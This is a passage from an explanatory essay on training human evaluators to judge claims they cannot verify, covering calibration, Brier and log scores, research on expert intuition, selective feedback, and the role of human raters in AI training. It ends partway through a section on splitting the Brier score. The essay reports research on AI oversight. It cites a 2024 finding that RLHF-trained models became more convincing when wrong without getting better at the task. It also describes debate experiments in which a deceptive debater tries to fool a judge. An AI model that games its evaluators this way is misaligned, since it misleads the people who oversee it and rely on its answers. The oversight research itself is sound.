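# Training human evaluators to give reliable judgements on claims they cannot verify directly

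## What does it mean to judge a claim well without being able to check it?

People often judge claims they cannot check, as when a patient judges a diagnosis or a manager judges an engineer's estimate. Companies that build AI systems now collect very large numbers of these judgements and use them to train the systems and to decide whether they are good enough to release. An *evaluator* is a person or AI system that judges a claim, often with a stated confidence. An *uncheckable claim* is one whose truth the evaluator cannot establish with the time, knowledge and access available, though it may well be true and someone else may be able to check it quickly. Researchers who study evaluator training try to find out how far practice and instruction can make judgements of such claims reliable. Judgements are reliable if they are right at a known rate and the evaluator's stated confidence reflects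 that rate.

On HealthTap, a website where physicians answer questions from the public, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). A doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a tube that drains the air. A language model answered that the surgery might help, though this was "not guaranteed". *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) prints the two answers side by side. A reader without medical training who sees only the second has very little basis for judging it, because it is short and cautious and sounds like something a doctor would say.

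The researchers collected 150 questions of this kind, and four practising physicians graded the model's answers. Lay participants then rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated the answers that the physicians had put in the low-accuracy group about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because three "maybe" grades out of four were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, and some of the doctors' replies were hasty and full of typos. Still, the participants' ratings did not depend mainly on accuracy.

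Professional raters can also be asked to judge claims they cannot check. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors who rated Google's Gemini model. They had been allowed to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, but under a new rule they reportedly had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms".

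### Four obstacles to checking

Evaluators often can't verify a claim because checking it would take too long. Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, which sets out a research agenda at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, describes a set of comprehension questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. Someone who has only a minute to search the story for keywords gets the questions wrong. Almost anyone could answer them by reading the whole story, but an evaluator with many items to judge won't read it all.

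Extra time helps much less when the evaluator lacks expertise. Bowman's colleagues also wrote questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a specialist in the right subfield can answer. Physicists do badly on the chemistry questions, even after searching through scientific papers for half an hour or more.

Other claims can't be checked until an outcome is known. Anyone will be able to check a forecast of next year's inflation, but not until next year. If an AI system proposes a molecule as a treatment for a new disease, experts can say whether the idea is sensible, but finding out whether it works takes laboratory and clinical tests. A long AI-written proof that mathematicians have not yet verified is a mixed case, because evaluators have to wait until someone with the expertise checks it.

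Some claims can't be checked by anyone, such as claims about a private conversation that left no record. Questions of value are a harder case, since philosophers dispute whether there is a fact to find. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest treating the right answer as the one a person would give after others had pointed out their biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. It defines the right answer, but no one can look that answer up, and the answers people actually give are unsteady. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, mentions that how wrong people judge an action to be can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally".

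The amount of feedback available for training evaluators depends on why they can't check a claim. An organiser can pay for a full check on a sample of the claims that are expensive to check, hire a specialist for the technical ones, and score forecasts once the outcomes are known. If no accessible fact would settle the claim, the organiser can at most examine how the evaluator reasoned, or test whether the verdict stays the same when the question is reworded.

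### What makes a judgement good

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right, regardless of the evaluator's confidence. But when a claim can't be checked, confidence is often more useful than the true-or-false answer, because people relying on the verdict can use the confidence to decide when to get a second opinion. Two other properties describe how good that confidence is. *Calibration* is how closely an evaluator's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated evaluator gives claims an 80% chance of being true, about 80% of them should be true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones.

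An evaluator can be well calibrated without being able to tell true claims from false ones, and vice versa. Suppose 50 out of 100 claims are true. Anna gives every claim a 50% chance of being true, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her answers are useless for telling which claims are true. Ben gives every true claim 60% and every false one 55%. He separates them perfectly, but if anything above 50% counts as a verdict of "true", he is right only half the time. Ben's problem is much easier to fix. Once somebody notices the pattern, they can move his threshold to 57% and he will be right every time, but no adjustment to Anna's numbers can add information she doesn't have.

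In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants' confidence carried no usable information about whether they were right, which is a failure of discrimination. The 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each medical answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They guessed correctly about half the time. For the doctors' answers, average confidence was 3.94 whether the guess was right or wrong. For the low-accuracy AI answers, it was 3.94 when the guess was right and 4.02 when it was wrong. These figures don't measure calibration directly, because a five-point rating isn't a probability, and guessing who wrote an answer is a different task from judging the medicine in it.

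To train or compare evaluators, organisers need to score their judgements numerically. The *Brier score* for one claim is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the evaluator gave to the claim and *o* is the outcome, 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The *logarithmic score*, in the form where lower is also better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to the actual outcome.

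| Confidence in the claim | Brier, claim true | Brier, claim false | Logarithmic, claim true | Logarithmic, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The main practical difference between the two penalties is in the bottom rows of the table. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a single false claim that an evaluator called certain makes their average penalty infinite, whatever their other scores. A score on one claim is weak evidence of an evaluator's skill, so organisers average scores over many claims.

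Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that an evaluator gets the best expected score by reporting their real belief. Under the Brier score, someone who believes a claim with probability *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. An evaluator who believes a claim at 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 70%. If they report 90%, they expect 0.25, the same as if they had reported 50% and expressed no opinion. Many reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and the outcome, the same evaluator would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so training with that penalty would teach people to exaggerate their confidence.

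*Agreement*, how often evaluators give the same verdict, is much easier to measure than accuracy because it requires no knowledge of the truth. Condorcet's jury theorem shows when agreement can substitute for accuracy. If eleven evaluators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Pooling verdicts amplifies the evaluators' tendency to be right or wrong, and evaluators who all find the same wrong answer persuasive will still agree closely with each other.

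*Validity* is how far a verdict or score tracks what it is meant to measure. Participants in the medical study found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' (about 4.5 out of 5 against 4.3), regardless of how accurate the AI answers were. If ease of reading affects ratings of trustworthiness, those ratings partly measure readability. Google's defence of its raters also depends on validity, because a score from someone who understood only the formatting may be a good measure of formatting, as long as nobody later uses it as a measure of truth.

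### How ratings become a training signal

Engineers usually train AI systems on human verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Typically, the system produces two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. Engineers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the original system over many rounds so that its answers receive higher predicted ratings.

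The facts affect this procedure only through the rater's judgement. Suppose a rater compares two programs, and the one with the tidier explanation has a bug that appears on rare inputs. A rater who can't see the bug marks that program as better. One rater's mistake averages out over many comparisons, but if most raters would make the same mistake, the reward model learns to score tidy explanations above working code, and each round of training pushes the system further towards producing them. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. As Irving and Askell point out, a system that learns from human data may have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best.

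*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that people evaluating a model's programs made errors 45.7% of the time after RLHF, up from 31.3% before it. The model's wrong answers had become more convincing, but its performance on the task had not improved. In a question-answering task, the trained model led people to mark more incorrect arguments as correct with complete confidence. Models optimised for a more accurate reward misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the cause was flaws in the reward rather than optimisation itself. These models are old, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model.

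Human ratings remain a large business. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media in September that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models. Some projects had more than 10,000, according to an internal document cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a summary of the same story. A contractor who had worked for several firms told 404 Media that they chose between answers at random or picked the worse one on purpose. This is only one anonymous person's account, but when the organiser can't check a claim either, they can't tell a careless verdict from a considered one.

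### Practising where somebody knows the answer

People improve at a task when they find out which of their attempts failed. Both scoring rules require the outcome *o*, which is unknown for an uncheckable claim, so they can't give evaluators this feedback. In the case of AI, Irving and Askell argue that developers with an independent source of truth would train the system on it directly and not need a human judge, while developers without one can't measure whether the judge was right.

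Evaluators usually practise on *known-answer items*, questions whose answers the organisers know and the evaluator does not. Organisers can withhold evidence, for example by asking the evaluator about a story after showing them only a few excerpts. They can also use a question with an agreed answer from a field the evaluator has never studied, or a forecast that has already resolved without the evaluator hearing the outcome. The evaluator cannot check the claim, but the organisers can still score the verdict, give feedback, and compare training methods.

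The arrangement assumes *transfer*, meaning that a skill learned on some tasks carries over to different ones. Known-answer items are questions that somebody managed to settle, and the claims that matter most may be hard for reasons that no settled question shares. Bowman plans to train judges extensively in domains where researchers can check the answers and then move them to much harder and more alien ones. He calls whether this works "a big open question". He also suggests that people may have blind spots that training can't remove, where they keep making the same mistake on a kind of argument however often someone corrects them.

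### The search for superjudges

Within AI safety, the question of whether people can learn to judge claims they cannot check goes back largely to a paper that Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, wrote as an appeal to social scientists. They did not present combining AI safety and social science as a new idea, and they credited earlier work such as experiments by the research organisation Ought on splitting hard questions into easier ones. They added a programme of experiments on the judge.

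In *debate*, two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. For example, a person might ask where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, but does need to follow the exchange and recognise which point settles it. The hope is that the most convincing argument available will be a true one when a capable opponent is free to attack it.

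Whether that holds depends on the judge. Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. On this view, judges who correct a bias once somebody exposes it will reach better answers than they could alone, because an honest debater will expose it. Judges who enjoy having the bias confirmed will reach worse answers, because a debater who wants to win will play to it. There should then be a threshold of ability above which debate helps judges and below which it fails. If this is right, even a little training could matter a lot, since a small improvement near the threshold would turn a harmful procedure into a useful one. But Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition". The range of ability between where debate fails and where it helps could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on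 many of them. They also don't claim to know which side of the threshold most people are on.

Irving and Askell drew their optimism from forecasting, where Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. They hoped that researchers might find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. They wanted to know how well untrained people judge, and which kinds of training, such as practice, argument mapping and peer review, improve their judgement. They also asked whether organisers can identify good judges, ideally with a filter that works without a source of truth, although researchers would need the truth at least once to test it. Finally, they asked whether ability in one domain carries over to others, which they considered necessary for trusting debate at all. Expertise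 often fails to generalise, but they had some hope that skill at evaluating arguments might generalise better because it is different from knowledge.

AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so the paper proposed that people play both the debaters and the judge. In one prototype, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and one of them lies about which animal it is. Both may draw rectangles on the image to support their claims, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel, the only evidence that cannot be false. The honest player usually won in informal play, by forcing the liar to defend claims about smaller and smaller regions. The paper cautioned against trusting this result, because a judge could undermine the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible. Human liars struggle to invent details that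 quickly, but an AI system might not.

The same worry led Irving and Askell to list requirements for a fair test. The experimenters must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible. The judge must have something to check, since nobody can learn anything from a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw. The liar must not give the lie away through human signs such as tone of voice or hesitation. These requirements are hard to meet together, because people who know enough to debate an interesting question are often bad at lying about it. Irving and Askell thought this was the most dangerous way for the research to go wrong, because clumsy liars can only make judges look better than they are. An experiment could then approve a method that fails once the debater is an AI system with a great deal of practice at winning.

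## When does practice make judgement reliable?

Irving and Askell's hope for superjudges assumes that people judge better after practice. Psychologists have argued for decades about when that happens. Gary Klein studied professionals at work and came to admire their intuition, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which people's intuition repeatedly failed. The two spent several years trying to identify where they disagreed, and found that they agreed on most points. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) try to determine which professionals' intuitive judgements deserve trust.

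Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews, expecting them to weigh up two options before acting, but they usually thought of only one, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead unless they saw a problem with it. Early in his career, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview, and felt he could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate.

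### Cues that predict, and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein explain the contrast with two conditions. The environment must contain cues that predict the outcome, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A building about to collapse in a fire very probably gives early signs, and an experienced commander has seen many fires and what followed. An interview may contain hardly any sign of how someone will perform in combat, however many interviews the assessor has done. They call an environment with good cues "high-validity", whether or not people judge it well.

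An expert doesn't need to be able to name the cues. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and drew up a list of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme for newcomers. This is encouraging for evaluator training, because the new nurses could use lessons from feedback that other people had received. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely, but they give no figures on whether its graduates catch more infections.

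The cues can also be imperfect. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they can learn to recognise the best bets, which raise their chance of winning. Share traders, by contrast, have very little to base a hunch on, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up.

People can't tell by introspection whether they have met these conditions. A hunch based on skill feels the same as one based on a crude rule of thumb, and people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, regardless of its quality. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat each other can make someone very sure. This is a problem for anyone judging a fluent AI answer, which can be entirely consistent and still be wrong. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend ignoring how sure the judge feels and asking whether the environment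 is predictable and what chance the judge has had to learn it.

### Occupations where experience pays

Shanteau (1992) had earlier reached much the same view in *Competence in experts* by comparing occupations. He argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had mostly studied people whose subject matter stays constant, such as physicists.

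In Shanteau's review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts showed real expertise, but experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The successful occupations tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience to learn from and good feedback. Larrick and Feiler's review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a consensus dating from the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

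I would be wrong to read Shanteau's lists as a league table, because researchers hold different occupations to different standards.

Researchers often rate fire commanders by asking their colleagues, but they compare clinicians' judgements with predictions from the best available statistical formula. A clinician could be more accurate than every novice and still be less accurate than the formula.

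Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. An auditor who is good with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* mentions a finding that expert auditors' assessments differed more from each other than less experienced auditors' did. When two auditors reach opposite verdicts on the same accounts, at least one is wrong, so disagreement limits how accurate the group can be.

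Kahneman and Klein use different examples to discuss whether experts notice the limits of their competence. Klein points to weather forecasters and engineers, who typically refuse to judge matters outside their field and know who could answer better. Kahneman is more struck by financial analysts, who may know a company very well and wrongly assume that this lets them tell whether its shares are underpriced. The analysts get good feedback on some short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. They may be rightly confident in those short-term judgements and extend that confidence to the long-term ones.

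### Weather forecasters, clinicians and political experts

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who learn from experience. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, then makes another forecast. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, there is some evidence that forecasters at the US National Weather Service show little or no overconfidence, and that the same is true of expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback. By comparison, experiments with more than 10,000 judgements found roughly 10 to 15 percent overconfidence when people predicted their own and others' behaviour.

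These comparisons don't prove that feedback caused the difference, since forecasters and oddsmakers may differ from other people in many ways, and rain may be easier to predict than behaviour. Forecasters also do better at routine predictions of temperature and rain than at predicting hail, which they have less practice with and which may also be harder to predict.

Clinical judgement looks much worse. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A meta-analysis published in 2000 covered 136 such comparisons, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians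 did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

These studies show that clinicians are often less accurate than formulas, but don't measure how much clinicians gain from experience. That would require comparing them with less experienced colleagues. Kahneman and Klein also object to the conclusion that clinicians are inept. The formulas were often wrong too, and the studies contain no clear case of a clinician overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. In their view, people find strong cues if they get enough practice and quick feedback. Formulas do better when the cues are weak, because they can detect small regularities and apply them consistently.

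An experiment by Lewis Goldberg shows how much that consistency matters. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 861 patients whose diagnoses came from other sources. For each clinician, he built a statistical model of how that clinician weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model used only its clinician's own weighting, so the clinicians must have applied their weightings inconsistently. Organisers could correct this kind of error without giving the clinicians any new feedback.

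In his first large study, Philip Tetlock found after fifteen years that highly educated and experienced political experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask how anyone could have predicted the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

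But experts might also all fail because none of them got usable feedback. A forecaster who waits ten years for an outcome may have forgotten why she made the forecast, and will see very few outcomes in her career. The record of Tetlock's later superforecasters would be very hard to explain if world events gave no usable cues. Their success shows that Kahneman and Klein's verdict can't cover political forecasting in general, and that the poor record of existing experts is weak evidence about what trained people could do. It doesn't show that anyone can forecast decades ahead.

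### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished environments by the feedback they give. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a post on the education blog Learning Spy, summarises his distinction as one between *kind* environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and *wicked* ones, where it is absent or biased. People may fail to improve without feedback, but biased feedback can make them worse and more confident at the same time.

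Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and the patients he suspected later fell ill. He had plenty of experience and prompt, unambiguous feedback, but the feedback was misleading because his examinations were spreading the disease.

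Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe a more ordinary case. A waiter in a busy restaurant believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. They tip well, perhaps because of the service. To find out whether he can predict tips, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well. That could cost him money, so he may reasonably prefer not to know. Einhorn and Hogarth stress that understanding the problem doesn't guarantee that he will learn from it.

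Misleading feedback seems to do most harm when people can't check it against their own perception. In *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task*, participants judged which way two lines were offset from each other. Biased feedback led to more mistakes when the offset was small, but not when it was large enough to see easily. An earlier experiment had found no effect of biased feedback, so the result is not settled. If the pattern holds for more complicated judgements, people evaluating claims they can't check would be especially vulnerable to misleading feedback, since they have little else to rely on.

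Good feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence either. Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence* describes a study in which people kept overly positive views of their abilities despite transparent, continuous performance data. The researchers suggest that people focus on favourable results and discount the rest. This is harder to reconcile with the weather forecasters, but judging one's general ability is different from estimating the chance of rain tomorrow.

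### When evaluators see only the claims they accepted

Evaluators often get *selective feedback*, in which they learn the outcomes of only the cases they approve. An employer finds out how the people she hired perform, but not how the applicants she rejected would have done. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, used selective feedback to help explain why people are very confident in judgement that studies show to be poor.

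Suppose an evaluator receives 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true. She can't tell which are which, and accepts 500 of them at random.

| Her verdict | True claims | False claims | What she finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 100 | 80% of her acceptances were right |
| Rejected | 400 | 100 | Nothing |

The evaluator thinks she is skilled because 80% of her acceptances were confirmed. Only 500 of her 1,000 verdicts were right, including the 100 false claims she correctly rejected, so she did no better than flipping a coin. Accepting every claim would have made her right 80% of the time.

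The 80% she sees is the *base rate*, the share of all the claims that are true, and has nothing to do with her ability. If only 200 of the 1,000 claims had been true, she would have seen 20% of her acceptances confirmed and thought herself hopeless, although half her verdicts would still have been right. Suppose a colleague with some real skill also accepts 500 of the original claims, 450 of them true. He sees 90% confirmed, and 60% of his verdicts are right. Neither can interpret their figure without knowing the base rate, which they can't learn from the accepted claims alone.

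Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined the quality of a person's judgement, the share of cases accepted, the base rate, and any effect of the decision itself on the outcome, such as the waiter's better service. They found a wide range of conditions in which people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgement.

Staff at child-protection hotlines decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) treats the outcome as observed only for those cases. Nobody learns how many of the dismissed reports were serious. Replacing the staff with an algorithm doesn't help by itself, because engineers would train it on the same incomplete records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess the accuracy of humans or machines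 on the cases without outcomes. It explores adding cases where human decisions agree to the training data, but the staff may agree because they share a mistake.

Experiments on selective feedback have been more reassuring than the theory. Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse. The participants seemed to fill in the missing outcomes from their general knowledge of the task. Three further experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) supported this account. When people didn't learn an outcome, they remembered the case as if it had turned out the way they thought most likely.

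This habit may protect people's accuracy while inflating their confidence. Someone who remembered only the confirmed acceptances might start to think that nearly every claim is true, and counting the rejected claims as false prevents that. But if the evaluator in the example assumes that all 500 of her rejections were right and adds her 400 confirmed acceptances, she will think that 90% of her verdicts were right, when the true figure is still 50%.

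In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) compared full feedback with selective feedback, given only after a positive decision, at base rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. Full feedback produced the best performance, but the difference was small after 300 practice trials. At the two higher base rates, people with selective feedback accepted fewer cases. One likely reason is that they discovered their wrong acceptances but never their wrong rejections, so nothing corrected them when they became too strict. Simulations suggested that they may also have been overconfident about cases where they got no feedback.

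I think these results are compatible with Einhorn and Hogarth's argument, which was mainly about confidence. The participants also had usable cues and hundreds of trials, so the experiments don't show what happens to an evaluator who starts with no skill and has little to learn from.

 

People can also make their own feedback selective. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. In *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) studied customers of a Dutch bank and participants in investment experiments. They found that investors who sold more often for a gain were overconfident about their ability, apparently because they learned from the gains and losses they had realised and neglected the rest of the portfolio. In the experiments, this also led them to take more risk.

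### Forensic examiners and the missing truth

Forensic examiners may practise for decades without learning how often they are right. An examiner might judge whether a suspect left a partial fingerprint at a crime scene, or whether the marks on two bullets came from the same gun, but in real cases nobody can look up the answer afterwards. Interviewers who try to detect lies have a similar problem, because liars rarely admit to lying later.

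Examiners get some feedback on their work, but it is a poor substitute for learning whether they were right. A second examiner may confirm the verdict, but someone with the same training may make the same mistake. A jury may convict the suspect, but partly because of the examiner's testimony, which puts the examiner in much the same position as the typhoid physician. Colleagues' opinions are also less informative here than in firefighting, where everyone can see how far the fire spread.

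A long career without a known mistake is therefore very weak evidence that an examiner is reliable. Suppose an examiner has given 10,000 opinions and 2% of them, or 200, were wrong. If each error has a 1 in 500 chance of coming to light, there is about a 67% chance that none has. The examiner would then have the same spotless record as a colleague who had never made a mistake. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever errors rarely surface.

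In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that forensic examiners' experience, confidence and professional standing cannot replace tests with known answers. To find out how often examiners are wrong, researchers have to give them samples whose source the researchers already know, then count the mistakes.

The FBI objected that the council had invented its own criteria for scientific validity and had overlooked published studies. This objection is mainly about which tests count, and it does not answer the council's point about experience. Many practitioners also objected, defending their methods by pointing to examiners' training and to the methods' long use in casework. The argument from training is the better one, because trainees can practise on prints whose source the instructor knows, and so may learn real cues before they see a case. But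 then the evidence for their skill is how they scored on those exercises, and thousands of unverified cases add little to it.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions leave open the possibility that forensic examiners are skilled. Fingerprints may well contain strong cues, and examiners may have learned to use them. But a court needs to know how often examiners are right, and even an excellent examiner cannot show that from casework alone.

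### Which failures training can repair

The remedy depends on why practice fails. If the evaluator can observe nothing that predicts the answer, training can't make her better at telling true claims from false ones, but it can teach her not to claim confidence she lacks. In the example of the 1,000 claims, an evaluator who can't tell them apart should give every claim an 80% chance of being true, for an average Brier penalty of 0.16. If she instead accepts half at random, rejects the rest and says she is certain each time, her average penalty is 0.5. To improve her judgements further, organisers have to change what she can observe, for example by giving her more documents, more time or an opposing expert. If the cues are weak but real, a formula that applies them consistently may do better than a person.

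Training can address missing feedback more directly than the other failures, by giving evaluators practice on items with known answers. Calibration experiments use the same approach to help people match their stated confidence to their accuracy. The programme for new nurses suggests that trainers can also teach cues that experienced people have already learned. Both methods work only if evaluators can transfer the skill to claims they cannot verify directly.

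Misleading feedback is harder to fix through instruction, because the evaluator's experience keeps contradicting the lesson. Warning her about selective feedback doesn't tell her which of her rejections were wrong, so the organiser also has to check some rejected claims. In the example, a full check of 50 randomly chosen rejected claims would show that about 40 were true, and she would stop thinking of herself as skilled. This takes more work than checking only the claims somebody plans to use, so organisers will be tempted to skip it.

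An organiser who sees poor judgement usually won't know which of these failures is responsible. Often the easiest way to find out is to give people plenty of practice on items with known answers, with quick and complete feedback. If they improve, feedback was at least part of what they lacked. If they don't, the cues may be missing, or people may need to be taught to use them rather than left to learn by trial and error.

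## What does calibration training teach?

Calibration training uses known-answer items only to bring people's stated confidence into line with how often they are right. In an experiment that later researchers built on, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980, *Training for calibration*) gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session.

The questions covered general knowledge and offered two answers. A trainee might have to say whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, or whether the birth of Mohammed came before Magna Carta. She picks an answer, then writes down the probability that it is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. After 200 questions, the trainer groups her answers by stated confidence and works out what share of each group was right. Plotting these shares against confidence gives her *calibration curve*, which runs along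 the diagonal if she is perfectly calibrated. If she said 90% on 40 questions and got 30 right, her curve is at 75% where it should be at 90%, so she can see that she was overconfident.

Stone and Opel (2000) report in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* that the trainer spent five to ten minutes going through the calibration curve and several scores with each person. In the next session, the trainee could try lower numbers and see whether the curve moved towards the diagonal.

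The trainees never found out which of their answers were right, but feedback on single answers may not help much with calibration anyway. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal asked people for 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Telling them only how the events turned out had very little effect, while feedback on their calibration improved it in one step, between the second and third sessions. One likely reason is that a single wrong answer given at 90% confidence doesn't show poor calibration, since one in ten such answers should be wrong. People would have to keep a tally to notice that one in four was actually wrong.

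Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that almost all the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) took the speed of learning as a sign that trainees had made a simple adjustment to the numbers they reported. Someone who learns that she is right only 75% of the time when she writes "90%" can write "75%" next time without thinking about the questions any differently. But other questions may need a different adjustment.

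### Easy and hard questions

Between three months and a year later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared 15 of their former trainees with 12 untrained people and 8 experts (*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, 1980). The experts were researchers and assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions. The untrained people's average confidence was 5.7 percentage points above their accuracy, while the trainees' was 2.9 points below and the experts' was 6.8 points below. The experts had apparently tried too hard to avoid overconfidence.

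The trainees had the best calibration scores, and they had become careful about claiming certainty. They said they were 100% sure of about 10% of their answers and were right on 96% of those. The untrained people said this about 22% of their answers and were right on only 85% of those. Some of the benefit seems to have lasted for months.

But training did not make people more sensitive to difficulty. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones, so their average confidence should have been about 23 points higher on the easy ones. On average, the untrained people's confidence rose only 37% as much as their accuracy, the trainees' 30% as much and the experts' 60% as much. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trainees may have looked well calibrated by luck, because they got about two-thirds of the questions right both in the final round of training and in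 this test. A harder test might have made them look overconfident again.

An organiser who trains evaluators on known-answer items would face the same problem. Suppose an evaluator learns to report about 67% confidence on items that she gets right 67% of the time. If she moves on to claims where she is right only half the time, she will probably lower her confidence too little. She would find this hard to notice, because people have no measure of a question's difficulty apart from how sure they feel about the answer.

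Koriat and colleagues tried to change how people arrive at their confidence. After choosing an answer, some participants had to write down the best reason against it before stating a probability. This improved their calibration, while writing a reason in favour made no difference, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Overconfidence therefore seems to come at least partly from neglecting the evidence against an answer, and not only from attaching the wrong number to a feeling. A calibration curve doesn't show people what that evidence is.

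### Splitting the Brier score

A trainee's Brier score can improve because her confidence is more realistic or because she has become better at telling true claims from false ones. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

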